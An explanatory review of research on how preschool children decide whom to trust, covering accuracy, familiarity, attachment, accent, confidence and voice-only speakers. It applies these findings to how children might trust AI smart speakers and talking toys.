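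Sobel and Finiasz think the ask question is harder because the child has to consider who is likely to know the answer. A child in bed who wonders about the wolves faces this kind of question, since she can ask the speaker or call for her mother.

### Reasoning about knowledge or preferring the better person

Psychologists disagree about why a child sides with the accurate woman. The child may reason that this woman knows what things are called, or she may form a general impression that one woman is good and the other is bad, and prefer the good one for everything. Both would lead her to the same choice in the standard task.

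There is good evidence that children rely on general impressions of a speaker. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, 162 preschoolers watched a cartoon in which one teacher praised children and gave them presents, while another only remarked that the children had finished. Nothing in the cartoon showed which teacher knew more words. The preschoolers preferred to believe the generous teacher about the names of new objects, and this preference was strongest in the youngest class.

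*The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) reviews findings that children aged three to five would rather learn words from a strong person than a weak one, and from an attractive person than an unattractive one. They also expect nice people to be clever. A person's physical disability or obesity can lower children's trust in them, according to *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*.

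Young children can keep track of who is good at what. Hermes and colleagues describe an experiment with one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. Children from the age of three went to the namer to learn what a toy was called and to the fixer when it was broken. A general impression of each person would not have been enough to guide these choices, since both were good at something.

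In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) tested the simpler explanation that children just pay more attention to the accurate speaker because her words match what they see, and so learn more from her. They reversed the usual order. Five-year-olds first saw two women each point to a different unfamiliar object and call it the "Mido". The children then saw the women name familiar things, and one woman called an apple a house.

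When the experimenter then asked which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 children (69%) chose the one that the accurate woman had pointed to. When the women's pictures were gone, 31 (74%) chose it. The children couldn't have been paying more attention to the accurate woman when they heard the word, because they didn't yet know that she was accurate. They also looked at each woman for about the same time, roughly 28 seconds, while the women were naming the familiar things.

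Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, used an eye-tracker, which records where a person looks, and found the same in five-year-olds. How long the children had watched each woman didn't predict whom they believed. Two-year-olds showed no preference for the accurate woman.

These experiments are strong evidence against the attention explanation but weaker evidence against the idea that children rely on general impressions. A child who decides that a woman is no good could reject everything she said earlier without thinking about what the woman knows. The best evidence for reasoning is that 16 of the 29 children in Schütte and colleagues' study, when asked why they had chosen that object, referred to how well the women had named things.

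Hermes and colleagues propose that both sides are right, and that children have two kinds of thinking. One is fast and automatic. It includes a tendency to believe people in general and, when there are two people, to trust the better one for everything. The other is slower, and children use it to work out what each person is good at. They turn to it when the fast kind doesn't settle the matter, provided they have the necessary knowledge and mental resources.

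In one experiment, the same children did two tasks. In the first, they met either a strong person and a weak one or an accurate person and an inaccurate one. They preferred the better person for every job, even expecting the strong person to know the names of new objects. In the second, they met a strong person and a knowledgeable one. They chose the strong person to lift things and the knowledgeable person to name objects, but only if they could say who was strong and who was smart.

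This account explains why the standard task has done so little to settle the dispute. One woman in the task is better than the other, so a child never has to go beyond a first impression.

However, the account can fit many results. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model* adds another fast rule, by which children associate an informant's surface features with her past behaviour. Every extra rule makes the account harder to refute. Hermes and colleagues also report that children with better executive function (the ability to hold information in mind and resist impulses) reasoned more often. But in *Savvy or haphazard?*, which compared selective-learning tasks with 176 children aged three to six, executive function didn't predict performance on any task. Children's scores on one task were also mostly unrelated to their scores on another.

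The dispute matters for talking toys because, if children rely on general impressions, a toy bear that tells wonderful stories will also seem a good source on wolves. If they reason about knowledge instead, they might realise that a good storyteller needn't know anything about wolves. The two-process account suggests that a child will rely on simple trust when she hears only one speaker, perhaps especially when she is tired.

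### When nobody contradicts the speaker

Children are much more credulous when they hear only one informant, as they usually do with a speaker in a bedroom. Hermes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly gave three-year-olds wrong hints about where an object was hidden. After eight such trials, the children still followed her hints. In similar experiments, children aged two to four kept believing an unreliable informant even when her hints conflicted with their own experience, when they had something to gain by ignoring her, and when the experimenter had introduced her as a "big liar".

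Some children did learn to ignore the bad advice, and they tended to be older or to have better executive function. For the others, knowing that somebody is unreliable may not be enough to make them ignore that person. Schmid and colleagues cite two studies in which preschoolers first met an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one, and then heard a new word from only one of them. When nobody offered a different word, the children accepted it from either speaker.

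Toddlers aged 18 to 24 months tend to learn a new word somewhat better from a lone speaker who has named things correctly than from one who hasn't. Schmid and colleagues doubt that this shows distrust, because an adult who calls everything by the wrong name is so odd that her behavior alone might make it harder for a toddler to learn.

A field experiment is more convincing because the children had something at stake. In *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, an unfamiliar adult told children aged three to six a statement the children knew was true or false, then tried to get them to come along to another part of the school grounds. Children were less willing to leave with a woman if she had said something false, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to leave with a man whether or not his statement was true. The two experiments involved 240 children.

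A child can hold a mistake against someone she can hear but not see. She may be more willing to do so when that person wants her to go somewhere than when the person only wants her to accept a new word, since she loses nothing by that. Believing what the speaker says about the wolves probably feels more like accepting a word.

Children can also spot mistakes more easily in the standard task than they can with a chatbot at home. If an informant calls a spoon a duck, any four-year-old will notice. A modern chatbot is very unlikely to make that kind of error. Its mistakes will mostly be about things the child doesn't know, so she can't judge its accuracy and has to rely on other cues.

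Children judge speakers partly by how much they tell them. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, showed 225 children aged 4 to 11 two animal puppets that explained made-up words. One puppet's explanations were true but useless, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". The other gave explanations the children couldn't check, such as that a dibleur is a bird. Even the youngest children preferred to ask and believe the informative puppet. They switched to the useless one only when the informative puppet's claims were plainly wrong. In a second study, 159 children also thought that more informative speakers knew more.

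Trusting a more detailed claim is often sensible, since people who know more can usually say more. But Bernard and colleagues point out that a more detailed claim has more ways of being false. If dibleurs turn out to be birds with black beaks, "a dibleur is a bird" is still true, but "a dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak" isn't. A language model can easily add details whether or not they are correct. If an AI speaker says that there are no wolves in the woods, only two foxes and a badger, a child may well find that answer more convincing than a plain no.

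A child can only keep track of an AI speaker's accuracy on questions whose answers she can check. Suppose a speaker answers 200 questions in a month. The child can check 150 of the answers herself, such as what colour bananas are, and all of these are right. Of the 50 she can't check, ten are wrong. The speaker is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on the questions where she depends on it, and she has never caught it in a mistake. *Living in a digital ecology* found that three- and four-year-olds can lose trust in an inaccurate voice assistant, but this child has seen no evidence that hers is inaccurate.

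A parent who overhears an AI speaker give a child a wrong answer can correct it. Schütte and colleagues' results suggest that a five-year-old might then doubt other things the speaker has already told her. She would have to remember which things came from the speaker, though, and Schütte and colleagues had to exclude seven children who couldn't keep track of which of two women had said what during a ten-minute session. If the speaker used a clone of her grandmother's voice, she would also have to know whether she had heard something from the speaker or from her grandmother.

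## When a familiar person is wrong

When a child watches a stranger in a film, she has almost nothing to judge the stranger by except whether the stranger names things correctly. But she has heard her own teacher name things correctly for months, and her grandmother for even longer. If the teacher suddenly calls a brush a plate, the child could forgive the mistake because of those months, or she could decide that the teacher isn't worth listening to today.

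In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris examined whether children keep trusting a familiar person who has been wrong. They tested 20 three-year-olds and 21 four-year-olds from two preschool sites in Buffalo, and 20 five-year-olds from two kindergarten classes at opposite ends of a school in Massachusetts. Each child watched films of their own teacher sitting beside an unfamiliar teacher.

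In the first of the experiment's three phases, the teachers gave different invented names for four unfamiliar objects and showed different uses for four others. For example, one teacher looked through a yellow sprinkler attachment like a telescope, and the other held it to her mouth and blew. Before the children had any evidence about who was more accurate, they chose their own teacher on 68% of trials at age three, 64% at age four and 78% at age five.

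Shyness can't easily explain this preference. A shy child might not want to ask a stranger a question, but the children also sided with their own teacher after the experimenter had repeated both answers.

In the second phase, the teachers named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. Half the children saw their own teacher get all four right while the stranger got all four wrong, and the other half saw the reverse. Every child named all four objects correctly despite hearing wrong names. In the third phase, the teachers gave invented names for four new objects. The table shows how often children then chose their own teacher.

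| What the children had seen | Question | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own teacher right, stranger wrong | Ask | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| | Endorse | 61% | 93% | 88% |
| Own teacher wrong, stranger right | Ask | 62% | 45% | 20% |
| | Endorse | 57% | 52% | 15% |

The five-year-olds who saw their teacher make mistakes had previously asked her 76% of the time and endorsed her answers 79% of the time. Afterwards they went to the stranger for almost everything. The four-year-olds ended up evenly split between the two, and their shift away from the teacher was too small to be statistically reliable. The three-year-olds hardly changed.

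Each figure in the table comes from only ten or eleven children, so some could easily be off by ten percentage points. The finding that accuracy matters more as children get older is much more reliable, because it comes from a comparison of all 61 children.

Corriveau and Harris think that three-year-olds notice a familiar person's mistakes but disregard them. They point out that children of this age hold mistakes against strangers, and still do so days later. This explains only half of the result, though. In the group where the stranger made the mistakes, the three-year-olds' preference for their own teacher should have grown, as the four-year-olds' did, but it stayed about the same (75% and 64% before, 70% and 61% after). Perhaps three-year-olds go with the person they know when one is available, without considering accuracy.

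### How children explain a teacher's mistakes

Corriveau and Harris also asked the children directly whether each teacher was "very good or not very good" at answering, and which one was better. They asked straight after the spoon and the brush, and again a few minutes later, after the last of the new objects. Among children whose own teacher had been wrong, this is how often the replies were correct:

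| | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the mistakes | 67% | 75% | 93% |
| A few minutes later | 27% | 54% | 90% |

By the end, most of the three-year-olds' replies credited their teacher with a better record than she had. Corriveau and Harris suggest that children misremember what doesn't fit their picture of a person, and compare this with an older experiment in which three- and four-year-olds misremembered more of what a man did on a visit to their day-care centre if they had expectations about him.

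Some children may simply have misunderstood which questions the experimenter was asking about. The experimenter used the same words both times, but by the second time the most recent questions were about objects nobody could name. A child who thought the experimenter meant those questions had no mistakes to report, and might well have said that her teacher did fine. The five-year-olds still mentioned the earlier mistakes, so they either remembered them better or understood the question differently.

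Finally, the experimenter reminded each child of one mistake and asked whether the teacher hadn't known the name or was "just pretending". When the child's own teacher had made the mistake, 40% of three-year-olds, 46% of four-year-olds and 50% of five-year-olds said she was pretending. When the stranger had made it, the figures were 20%, 20% and 30%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is suggestive at best. Children could also reasonably think their teacher was pretending, since preschool teachers do play silly games.

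However, children who excused their teacher's mistakes don't seem to have kept trusting the names she gave. Five of the ten five-year-olds who saw their teacher make mistakes said she was pretending. Together, the ten endorsed her names on only six of 40 trials. Even if all six came from the five children who excused her, those children sided with her just 30% of the time.

An apology also has a limited effect. In Ronfard and Lane (2016), *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant’s ongoing accuracy*, 120 children aged four to seven played a game in which a woman looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. She was wrong once in four rounds, and half the children then heard her say she was sorry and had made a mistake. Those children were more likely to call the error an accident, but no more likely to follow her advice on the next round.

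### Why familiar people start with an advantage

Corriveau and Harris consider four reasons why children might prefer a familiar teacher before they have seen either teacher tested. One is that people come to like whatever they see often. Another is that the children respect the familiar teacher's authority, but the preschools gave no formal lessons, and the five-year-olds, who did have some, didn't show a reliably stronger preference than the younger children.

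Older children did not trust their teacher more than younger children did, although they had heard and checked more of what she said, and three-year-olds did not care when she got things wrong. This suggests that the children's trust did not come from keeping a record of the many times she was right, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought adults come to believe testimony.

Corriveau and Harris favour the remaining explanation, that months of friendly contact make a person seem better in every way, including better informed. They cite an experiment in which one animal puppet caressed the experimenter and another hit him. When the puppets then disagreed about a hidden object, children aged three to five tended to agree with the nice one.

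The Buffalo teachers also rated how close they were to each child and how much conflict there was between them. Neither rating predicted the child's trust, but the ratings varied little because the teachers reported a fairly close relationship with nearly every child.

### When the familiar person is the child's mother

Relationships between children and their mothers vary more. In *Young children's trust in their mothers' claims*, Corriveau, Harris and colleagues (2009) followed 147 children whom researchers had seen as babies in the Strange Situation, a procedure that records how a baby behaves when the mother leaves an unfamiliar room and comes back. At 15 months, 96 of the babies were secure, meaning they used their mother as a safe base for exploring. Another 26 were avoidant, tending to explore alone and keep away from her. Nine were resistant, staying close to her, watching her anxiously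 and rejecting a stranger's attempts to play. The other 16 were disorganised and showed confused behaviour around her, such as freezing.

At 50 months, the children heard their mother and a woman they had never met give conflicting names and uses for unfamiliar objects. At 61 months, they saw computer-made pictures of two things blended together. Some were even blends, such as half cow and half horse, and the mother and the stranger each named a different half. In the uneven blends, the mother always named the smaller part. For example, she called a creature that was three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish a fish, and the stranger called it a bird.

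This is how often the children chose their mother, with the ask and endorse questions combined:

| | Secure | Avoidant | Resistant | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | 67% | 58% | 74% | 63% |
| Even blends | 64% | 47% | 72% | 52% |
| Blends that looked more like the stranger's answer | 44% | 34% | 58% | 52% |

Secure children relied on their mother when they had no other evidence, and leaned towards the stranger when what they saw supported her. Avoidant children had no clear preference for their mother on any task, and clearly preferred the stranger on the uneven blends. Resistant children relied on their mother most, and did not favour the stranger even on the uneven blends. Corriveau and colleagues warn that nine resistant children are too few to draw firm conclusions from. The differences between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for vocabulary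 and social class.

Secure children were the best calibrated of the four groups in this experiment, but their mothers still influenced them strongly. They endorsed their mother's name for the uneven blends 40% of the time. In earlier work with the same pictures, two- to five-year-olds usually named them by what they mostly looked like, so some children must have called a bird a fish because their mother did, even though another adult had just said it was a bird.

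These results also make it unlikely that children trust their mothers only for naming things correctly, since an avoidant child's mother presumably names objects as accurately as any other mother. But she may differ in other ways that could reasonably affect a child's trust. Corriveau and colleagues cite findings that mothers of secure children are better at reading what their babies think and feel, and at adjusting their help when teaching them a difficult task. A child who trusts such a mother more may be responding to her history of being helpful as well as to affection.

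A smaller study, *Shall I Trust You?*, suggests that secure children may also be more trusting of other people. More securely attached three-year-olds were readier to go along with a human play partner's choices, even in the part of the game meant to reduce their trust. This group had only 17 children, and five-year-olds showed no such link, so the result may not hold up.

### Familiar or similar

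Children can be drawn to people who are like them as well as to people they know. Reyes-Jáquez and Echols (2013) tested similarity and familiarity separately in experiments with 184 children aged three to five. The experiments used pairs of puppets, one of which was either similar to the child or already familiar to her. In both cases, children initially preferred that puppet as a source of information.

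When the similar puppet then turned out to be accurate or inaccurate, children adjusted their preference accordingly, but five-year-olds were less likely to avoid an inaccurate puppet if it was similar to them. In the other experiment, children learned that the familiar puppet was similar to them or different from them. This made no difference to the three- and four-year-olds, but the five-year-olds preferred to interact with a similar puppet whether or not it was the familiar one.

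Five-year-olds stopped trusting their own teacher after four mistakes but were more forgiving of a puppet that resembled them. The two findings are hard to compare directly because children can't know a puppet as well as they know their kindergarten teacher. They suggest that familiarity matters most to younger children, and that similarity starts to matter more as the influence of familiarity declines.

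In their summary of the field, Corriveau, Kurkul and Arunachalem (2016) write that past accuracy outweighs an informant's age, familiarity and accent, though they note that Reyes-Jáquez and Echols's study may be an exception. The claim about familiarity is true only of older children. In the experiment they cite, five-year-olds put accuracy first, four-year-olds were undecided and three-year-olds kept trusting their teacher.

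### Trust as a running count

A simple calculation shows what a child would do if she trusted people purely on their record. The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that her trust in a person is the share of that person's answers that she remembers as right:

trust = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A stranger has no answers yet, so the child assumes one right and one wrong and estimates the stranger's accuracy at 50%. She remembers 20 right answers and one wrong one from her teacher, an accuracy of 20/21, or 95%. The teacher then gets four names wrong and falls to 20/25, or 80%. The stranger gets the same four right and rises to 5/6, or 83%. The stranger is ahead after only four questions because the stranger's record was so short that each answer changed it a lot.

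If the mistakes are the stranger's instead, the teacher ends at 24/25, or 96%, and the stranger at 1/6, or 17%.

Suppose the child picks each person in proportion to her trust in them. Before the mistakes, she would choose her teacher 95/(95 + 50) of the time, or 66%. The table compares this calculation with the choices children made in Corriveau and Harris's study, averaged over the ask and endorse questions.

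| How often the child chooses her own teacher | Calculation | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 66% | 68% | 64% | 78% |
| After her teacher is wrong and the stranger right | 49% | 60% | 49% | 18% |
| After her teacher is right and the stranger wrong | 85% | 66% | 93% | 89% |

The four-year-olds' choices come very close to the calculation. It assumes 20 right answers, far too few for a real teacher, but a realistic number changes the result less than one might expect. If she had given 2,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones, four more mistakes would leave her trust score at 95%, but the child would choose her only 53% of the time because the stranger's score has risen so much.

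The five-year-olds lost trust in their teacher much more sharply than the calculation predicts. Their 18% is close to the 17% it predicts for two strangers, one with four wrong answers and the other with four right. They may have ignored the teacher's earlier record and judged both women on the last four answers. Or they may have considered the whole record but chosen whoever had the better one, in which case the stranger's lead of 83% to 80% would be enough for them to choose her nearly every time.

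An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by having the teacher make only one mistake while the stranger gets one name right. The teacher's overall record would still be much better, at 91% to 67%. A five-year-old who goes by the whole record should keep trusting the teacher, while one who goes by the latest answers should switch to the stranger.

The three-year-olds treated a stranger who gave four right answers much the same as one who gave four wrong answers. No choice of starting numbers fits this result, because the accurate stranger should attract far more children whatever the teacher's history.

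Pasquini and colleagues left open whether children count a person's mistakes or track how often she is wrong. Ronfard and Lane's sticker game tests this more directly. The woman made her one mistake in the first, second or third round, so by the next round the children had seen her get none out of one, one out of two, or two out of three right. The children trusted her more when her overall record was better, whereas a child who counted only mistakes would have trusted her equally in all three cases.

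The calculation above gives the same order (33%, 50% and 60%). It also ignores when a mistake happened, and Ronfard and Lane found no robust sign that early or late mistakes counted for more. Their finding is some evidence against the idea that older children judge people on their latest answers, although children may judge a teacher they have known for months differently from a stranger they met a few minutes ago. But most children followed the woman's advice in the first round, before they knew anything about her, so the calculation's starting trust of 50% is too low.

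Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, developed a fuller model in which the child asks herself two things about an informant, whether she knows the answer and whether she means to help. In their notation, s is the true name of an object, ℓ is the name that the informant gives, k is whether she is knowledgeable and h is whether she is helpful:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

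The left side is what the child believes after hearing the name. The first term on the right is how likely this kind of informant is to give that name, and the other terms are what the child believed beforehand. If the child already knows that the object is a spoon, hearing "duck" can only teach her about the informant. If she doesn't know what the object is, she uses her opinion of the informant to work out its name.

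Shafto and colleagues gave the teacher a starting score of 0.95 for both knowledge and helpfulness, with a strength of 5, which is like having already seen 4.75 good answers and 0.25 bad ones. A stranger started at 0.6 with a strength of 1. The model's predictions favored the teacher at first and switched to the stranger after the teacher made mistakes.

The four-year-olds were evenly split, so Shafto and colleagues overstate the result when they report that children of this age do the same. They also set the teacher's starting score to reflect the children's past experience with her rather than estimating it from the children's answers, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

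One explanation for three-year-olds' behavior is that younger children expect everybody to be helpful. The model fitted three-year-olds best with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a strength of 3, compared with 0.6 and 1 for four-year-olds. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, extended the analysis to experiments with people from eight months old to adulthood. They found that reasoning about other people's intentions changes a good deal with age, while reasoning about what others know hardly changes.

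In contrast to earlier work, *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) reports that a model based on past accuracy describes four-year-olds well, but that three-year-olds show only limited signs of tracking accuracy. The three-year-olds who watched their teacher call a brush a plate fit this account better than the earlier one, because mistakes did not reduce their trust in either the teacher or a stranger.

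Shafto and colleagues' model also does not account for pretending. It treats a speaker who knows the right name but gives a wrong one as unhelpful, and assigns her less trust. Yet nearly half the children who saw their own teacher make mistakes chose pretending as the explanation. A grandmother who pretends that a wolf once ate her bicycle knows better and means well, so a child needs some way to disregard the claim when deciding how much to trust her.

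## What the voice alone conveys: accent, confidence and an unseen speaker

A child can hear roughly where an unfamiliar speaker comes from and how sure they sound within seconds, before the speaker has given any right or wrong answers. A company that builds a talking toy chooses its accent and tone, so it matters how much weight children give these cues.

### Accent

Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, tested whether an accent affects what children learn about things unrelated to language. They filmed two English-Spanish bilingual women reading the opening of *Curious George*, each once with an American accent and once with a Spanish one. Every child watched one woman speak with an American accent and the other with a Spanish one. The researchers varied which woman had which accent between children, so a child's liking for one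 woman's face or voice couldn't produce the result.

Two women, one with an American accent, each read aloud for about ten seconds and then silently showed different uses for four odd objects. One woman rolled a wooden juicer along the table, for example, and the other hammered with it. The 23 four- and five-year-olds, all native English speakers, wanted to ask the woman with the American accent 70% of the time and accepted her use of the object 67% of the time.

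A second experiment, with 20 children, tested whether they had preferred her only because they understood her story better and thought her more helpful. The women read from a version of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, which conveyed nothing useful in either accent. The preference was at least as strong, at 74% on the ask question and 70% on the endorse question.

Kinzler and colleagues think that children look to members of their own community because those people know how things are done there. They predict that accent will matter most for knowledge that varies from place to place, such as when people use a particular tool. Whether wolves live in the woods behind the house is also local knowledge. But Kinzler and colleagues leave open the possibility that a native accent makes a person seem better at everything, in which case it would sway a child as much on questions about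 planets as on questions about wolves. They note that the children they tested spoke only their society's main language, and that children who grow up with several languages may respond differently.

In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) then tested accent against accuracy. The 61 children chose between the two women's made-up object names before and after one woman misnamed familiar objects, much as in Corriveau and Harris's study of children's own teachers. The table shows how often children chose the native-accented woman or their own teacher, with the ask and endorse questions combined.

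| Whom the children chose | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker, before any evidence | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Native speaker, after she was wrong and the other woman right | 49% | 30% | 25% |
| Own teacher, before any evidence | 68% | 64% | 78% |
| Own teacher, after she was wrong and the other woman right | 60% | 49% | 18% |

A native accent and a familiar face give a speaker about the same initial advantage. However, four-year-olds abandoned an inaccurate native speaker but were evenly split over an inaccurate teacher. These later figures each come from only nine to eleven children, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. A difference makes sense, though, because a four-year-old knows far more about her teacher than about a stranger with a native accent. A toy that is familiar only in its accent should therefore lose her trust sooner than a teacher would, if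 she notices its mistakes.

Children also excused the native speaker's mistakes more often. When she had been wrong, 70% of three-year-olds, 64% of four-year-olds and 55% of five-year-olds said she was "just pretending". When the woman with the Spanish accent had been wrong, 20%, 23% and 42% said so. A second experiment, with 72 four-year-olds, suggests that this leniency depends on hearing a foreign accent alongside the native one. When an inaccurate native speaker appeared beside a woman with a foreign accent, 70% of the children said she was pretending, compared with 33% when both women had native accents. A child alone with one AI speaker has no foreign accent to compare it with, so a local accent may make the child less forgiving of its mistakes than children were in the laboratory.

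An accent also changes how children judge errors in a person's speech. Rett and White (2022), in *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers*, played recordings over headphones to 80 Canadian children aged five and six, who saw only photographs of the speakers. In each pair of speakers, both women named familiar things correctly, but one used the wrong verb, as in "That are a crayon." The two women then used the same new word, such as "mido", for different toys.

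When both women had native accents, children chose the grammatical speaker's toy 75% of the time. When both had Chinese accents, they chose it 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. In both cases, most children could point out which woman "said silly things", so they had heard the errors. They may have attributed a foreign speaker's errors to her coming from somewhere else, which doesn't affect whether she knows what a mido is. But in a second experiment, 40 children preferred a grammatical foreign speaker to one who put her words in the wrong order.

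Children of this age therefore treat bad grammar in a native accent as a warning sign. Language models rarely make such errors, so a child will seldom get that warning from an AI speaker, even when its answer is wrong.

### Sounding sure

Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds films of two women who disagreed about unfamiliar animals. One woman said "Oh, I know!" in a firm tone, with a satisfied look and a raised finger. The other said "I guess", let her voice rise at the end, shrugged and looked puzzled.

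Half the children knew nothing else about the women, and they sided with the confident one on 58.8% of trials. This effect is small (d = 0.31), compared with a median d of 0.96 for past accuracy among four-year-olds on the endorse question. The children had noticed the difference in manner, however, as 37 of the 48 chose the confident woman when the experimenter asked which was smarter.

The other half of the children first heard the women talk about familiar animals. The confident woman was wrong every time, claiming for instance that whales live in the ground, and the hesitant woman was right. These children then sided with the confident woman on 40.5% of trials, below chance.

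Accuracy mattered more than confidence, but not by much. In Pasquini and colleagues' films, where the women differed only in accuracy, four-year-olds accepted the always-accurate woman's names 88% of the time. Here the figure for the accurate but hesitant woman was 59.5%. The comparison is rough because the materials differed, but a confident manner seems to make up for a good part of the trust a speaker loses by being wrong.

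The younger half of these children, up to about five years and one month, sided with the confident but inaccurate woman 49% of the time, compared with 32% for the older half. The age trend remained when the researchers left out children who couldn't remember which woman had been right, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Younger children may not yet realise that a good record is better evidence than a confident manner, or they may realise it but find it hard to ignore the manner of the person in front of them.

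Even older children have trouble judging a speaker whose confidence is only sometimes justified. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One sounded sure both times. The other sounded sure only about the fact she had right, so her confidence was the better guide to the truth. Adults later believed the second witness, unless they were under extra mental load. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who always sounded sure.

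A child who hears someone sound confident might conclude that the person is knowledgeable in general, or only that she knows this particular thing. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 51 four- and five-year-olds. Two women named pictures, one confidently and one hesitantly, but the pictures faced away from the children, so they couldn't tell who was right. The women then gave different invented names for new objects, and for some of the children they swapped manners at this point.

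The children sided with whoever sounded sure at that moment 73% of the time. The swap made hardly any difference, with 71% for children who saw it and 75% for those who didn't. In another experiment with 41 children, the experimenter read out names in a neutral voice and said the women had written them down. The children chose the word from the woman who had sounded confident earlier 50% of the time, although 28 of them remembered which woman that was. They didn't reliably expect her to know more about bugs or planets either.

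Two- and three-year-olds sided with the currently confident woman 55% of the time, no better than chance. They often seemed to repeat the last word they had heard.

Juteau and colleagues find this reassuring for parents and teachers, since a four-year-old is unlikely to stop trusting someone who once admitted doubt. The same should apply to an AI speaker that sounds unsure about wolves and then answers the next question firmly. But a speaker that always sounds sure benefits from its confidence again with each answer, even if its last one was wrong.

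In both sets of films, the women showed their confidence with their faces and hands as well as their voices, but an AI speaker has no face or hands. Some older experiments that Juteau and colleagues describe are closer to the case of an AI speaker. Two puppets made conflicting statements about which box held candy, and four- and five-year-olds followed the puppet that said "know" rather than the one that said "think". An AI speaker's language model chooses such words and its speech program chooses the tone, so the speaker can say "I think" in a voice that sounds completely certain.

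### Clear sound

Children also tend to believe what is easy to hear. In *The medium helps the message*, Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014) had 81 French children listen to two toy figures disagree about which box held a ball. The figures spoke in the recorded voices of volunteers. The researchers added a low roar, like a waterfall, to both statements, but made it much louder in one. Every child could still repeat the noisier statement correctly.

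Three-year-olds chose the clearer statement 44% of the time, four-year-olds 59% and five-year-olds 66%. Only the two older groups differed reliably from chance, and a second experiment with 78 children had similar results. The three-year-olds seem not to have noticed the difference in quality, since another group of three-year-olds couldn't reliably rate the clear recordings as clearer.

The effort of listening seems to have driven the children's choices. In a third experiment, four-year-olds responded to the clear sentences about 0.18 seconds faster than to the noisy ones. The children weren't choosing the speaker they liked better, because they expressed no preference for the figure with the clearer voice.

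If children are more likely to believe speech that takes less effort to understand, a familiar voice may have an advantage unrelated to affection. Flaherty found that children can follow their own mother through more competing noise than they can a stranger, so the mother's claims may also seem slightly more believable in a noisy room. None of these experiments directly tested whether easier listening makes her more believable.

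### Hearing a speaker without seeing her

A child usually has only a voice to go on when listening to an AI speaker, but can also see the face of a person in the room. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, studied how this difference affects three-year-olds by hiding stickers and giving the children false clues about where to look.

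In the first study, the experimenter either told the child the wrong place to look for a sticker or silently put an arrow on it. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place and found the sticker about five times out of eight, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Those who heard the false claim found it 1.4 times out of eight on average, and about half of them never caught on.

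Jaswal and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds have a specific bias towards believing what people say, beyond their general trust in people. Jaswal calls it a shortcut that saves children from evaluating every claim, and it works because parents usually tell the truth.

*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers another possible explanation, which is that arrows on cups are an unfamiliar way to communicate. A child who finds nothing under the arrow can keep trusting the adult and decide that the arrow meant something else, perhaps that the cup was empty. The child can't easily decide that "it's under this one" means the opposite. The paper also cites an experiment in which three-year-olds kept searching under an empty bowl longer when an adult pointed to it than when the adult put a marker on it. Children's trust therefore seems to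 extend to familiar gestures as well as speech, but an ordinary smart speaker can't point.

In Jaswal and colleagues' second study, some three-year-olds could both see and hear the adult who misled them, and others could only hear her. The children who could see her were more likely to believe her. A voice alone should therefore have somewhat less influence on a three-year-old than the same person speaking in the room. The study compared two ways of hearing a false claim, though, so it doesn't show that children are sceptical of voices they can't identify.

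A small study of older children partly supports this. In *The Relationship Between Media Richness and Children's Trust*, Nguyen, Reed and Scofield (2023) tested 64 children aged five and seven over Zoom. Half could see the researcher and half could only hear her. She showed them ambiguous pictures and contradicted whatever they said, so if a child called a heart blue, she called it green. A second researcher later asked about the same pictures. Children who had seen the first researcher changed their answers more often, but they had also protested more when she contradicted them.

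The five-year-olds also tended to wait longer for the first researcher to come back with stickers if they had seen her, while the seven-year-olds waited about as long either way. The evidence is weak because it comes from a student poster with 32 children in each group. Still, if children are less inclined to argue with a voice they can't see, a child may doubt an AI speaker's answer without saying anything her parents would overhear.

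### What designers already choose

Designers probably give a product a clear, confident, local-sounding voice to make it pleasant and easy to follow. These experiments suggest that such a voice may also make children more likely to believe what the product says.

How confident people sound is at least loosely related to what they know. In an invented example, a neighbour answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. She sounds sure about 72 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so she is right 89% of the time when she sounds sure (72/81) and 42% of the time when she hesitates (8/19). A child who notices her hesitation has some warning of 11 of her 20 mistakes.

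Suppose an AI speaker also gets 80 of the 100 right but uses the same assured tone for every answer, including the 20 it gets wrong, so its sure-sounding answers are right 80% of the time. A child who has learned from her neighbour how often sure-sounding answers are right will expect 89%. She will trust the speaker too much, even though it is as accurate overall as the neighbour.

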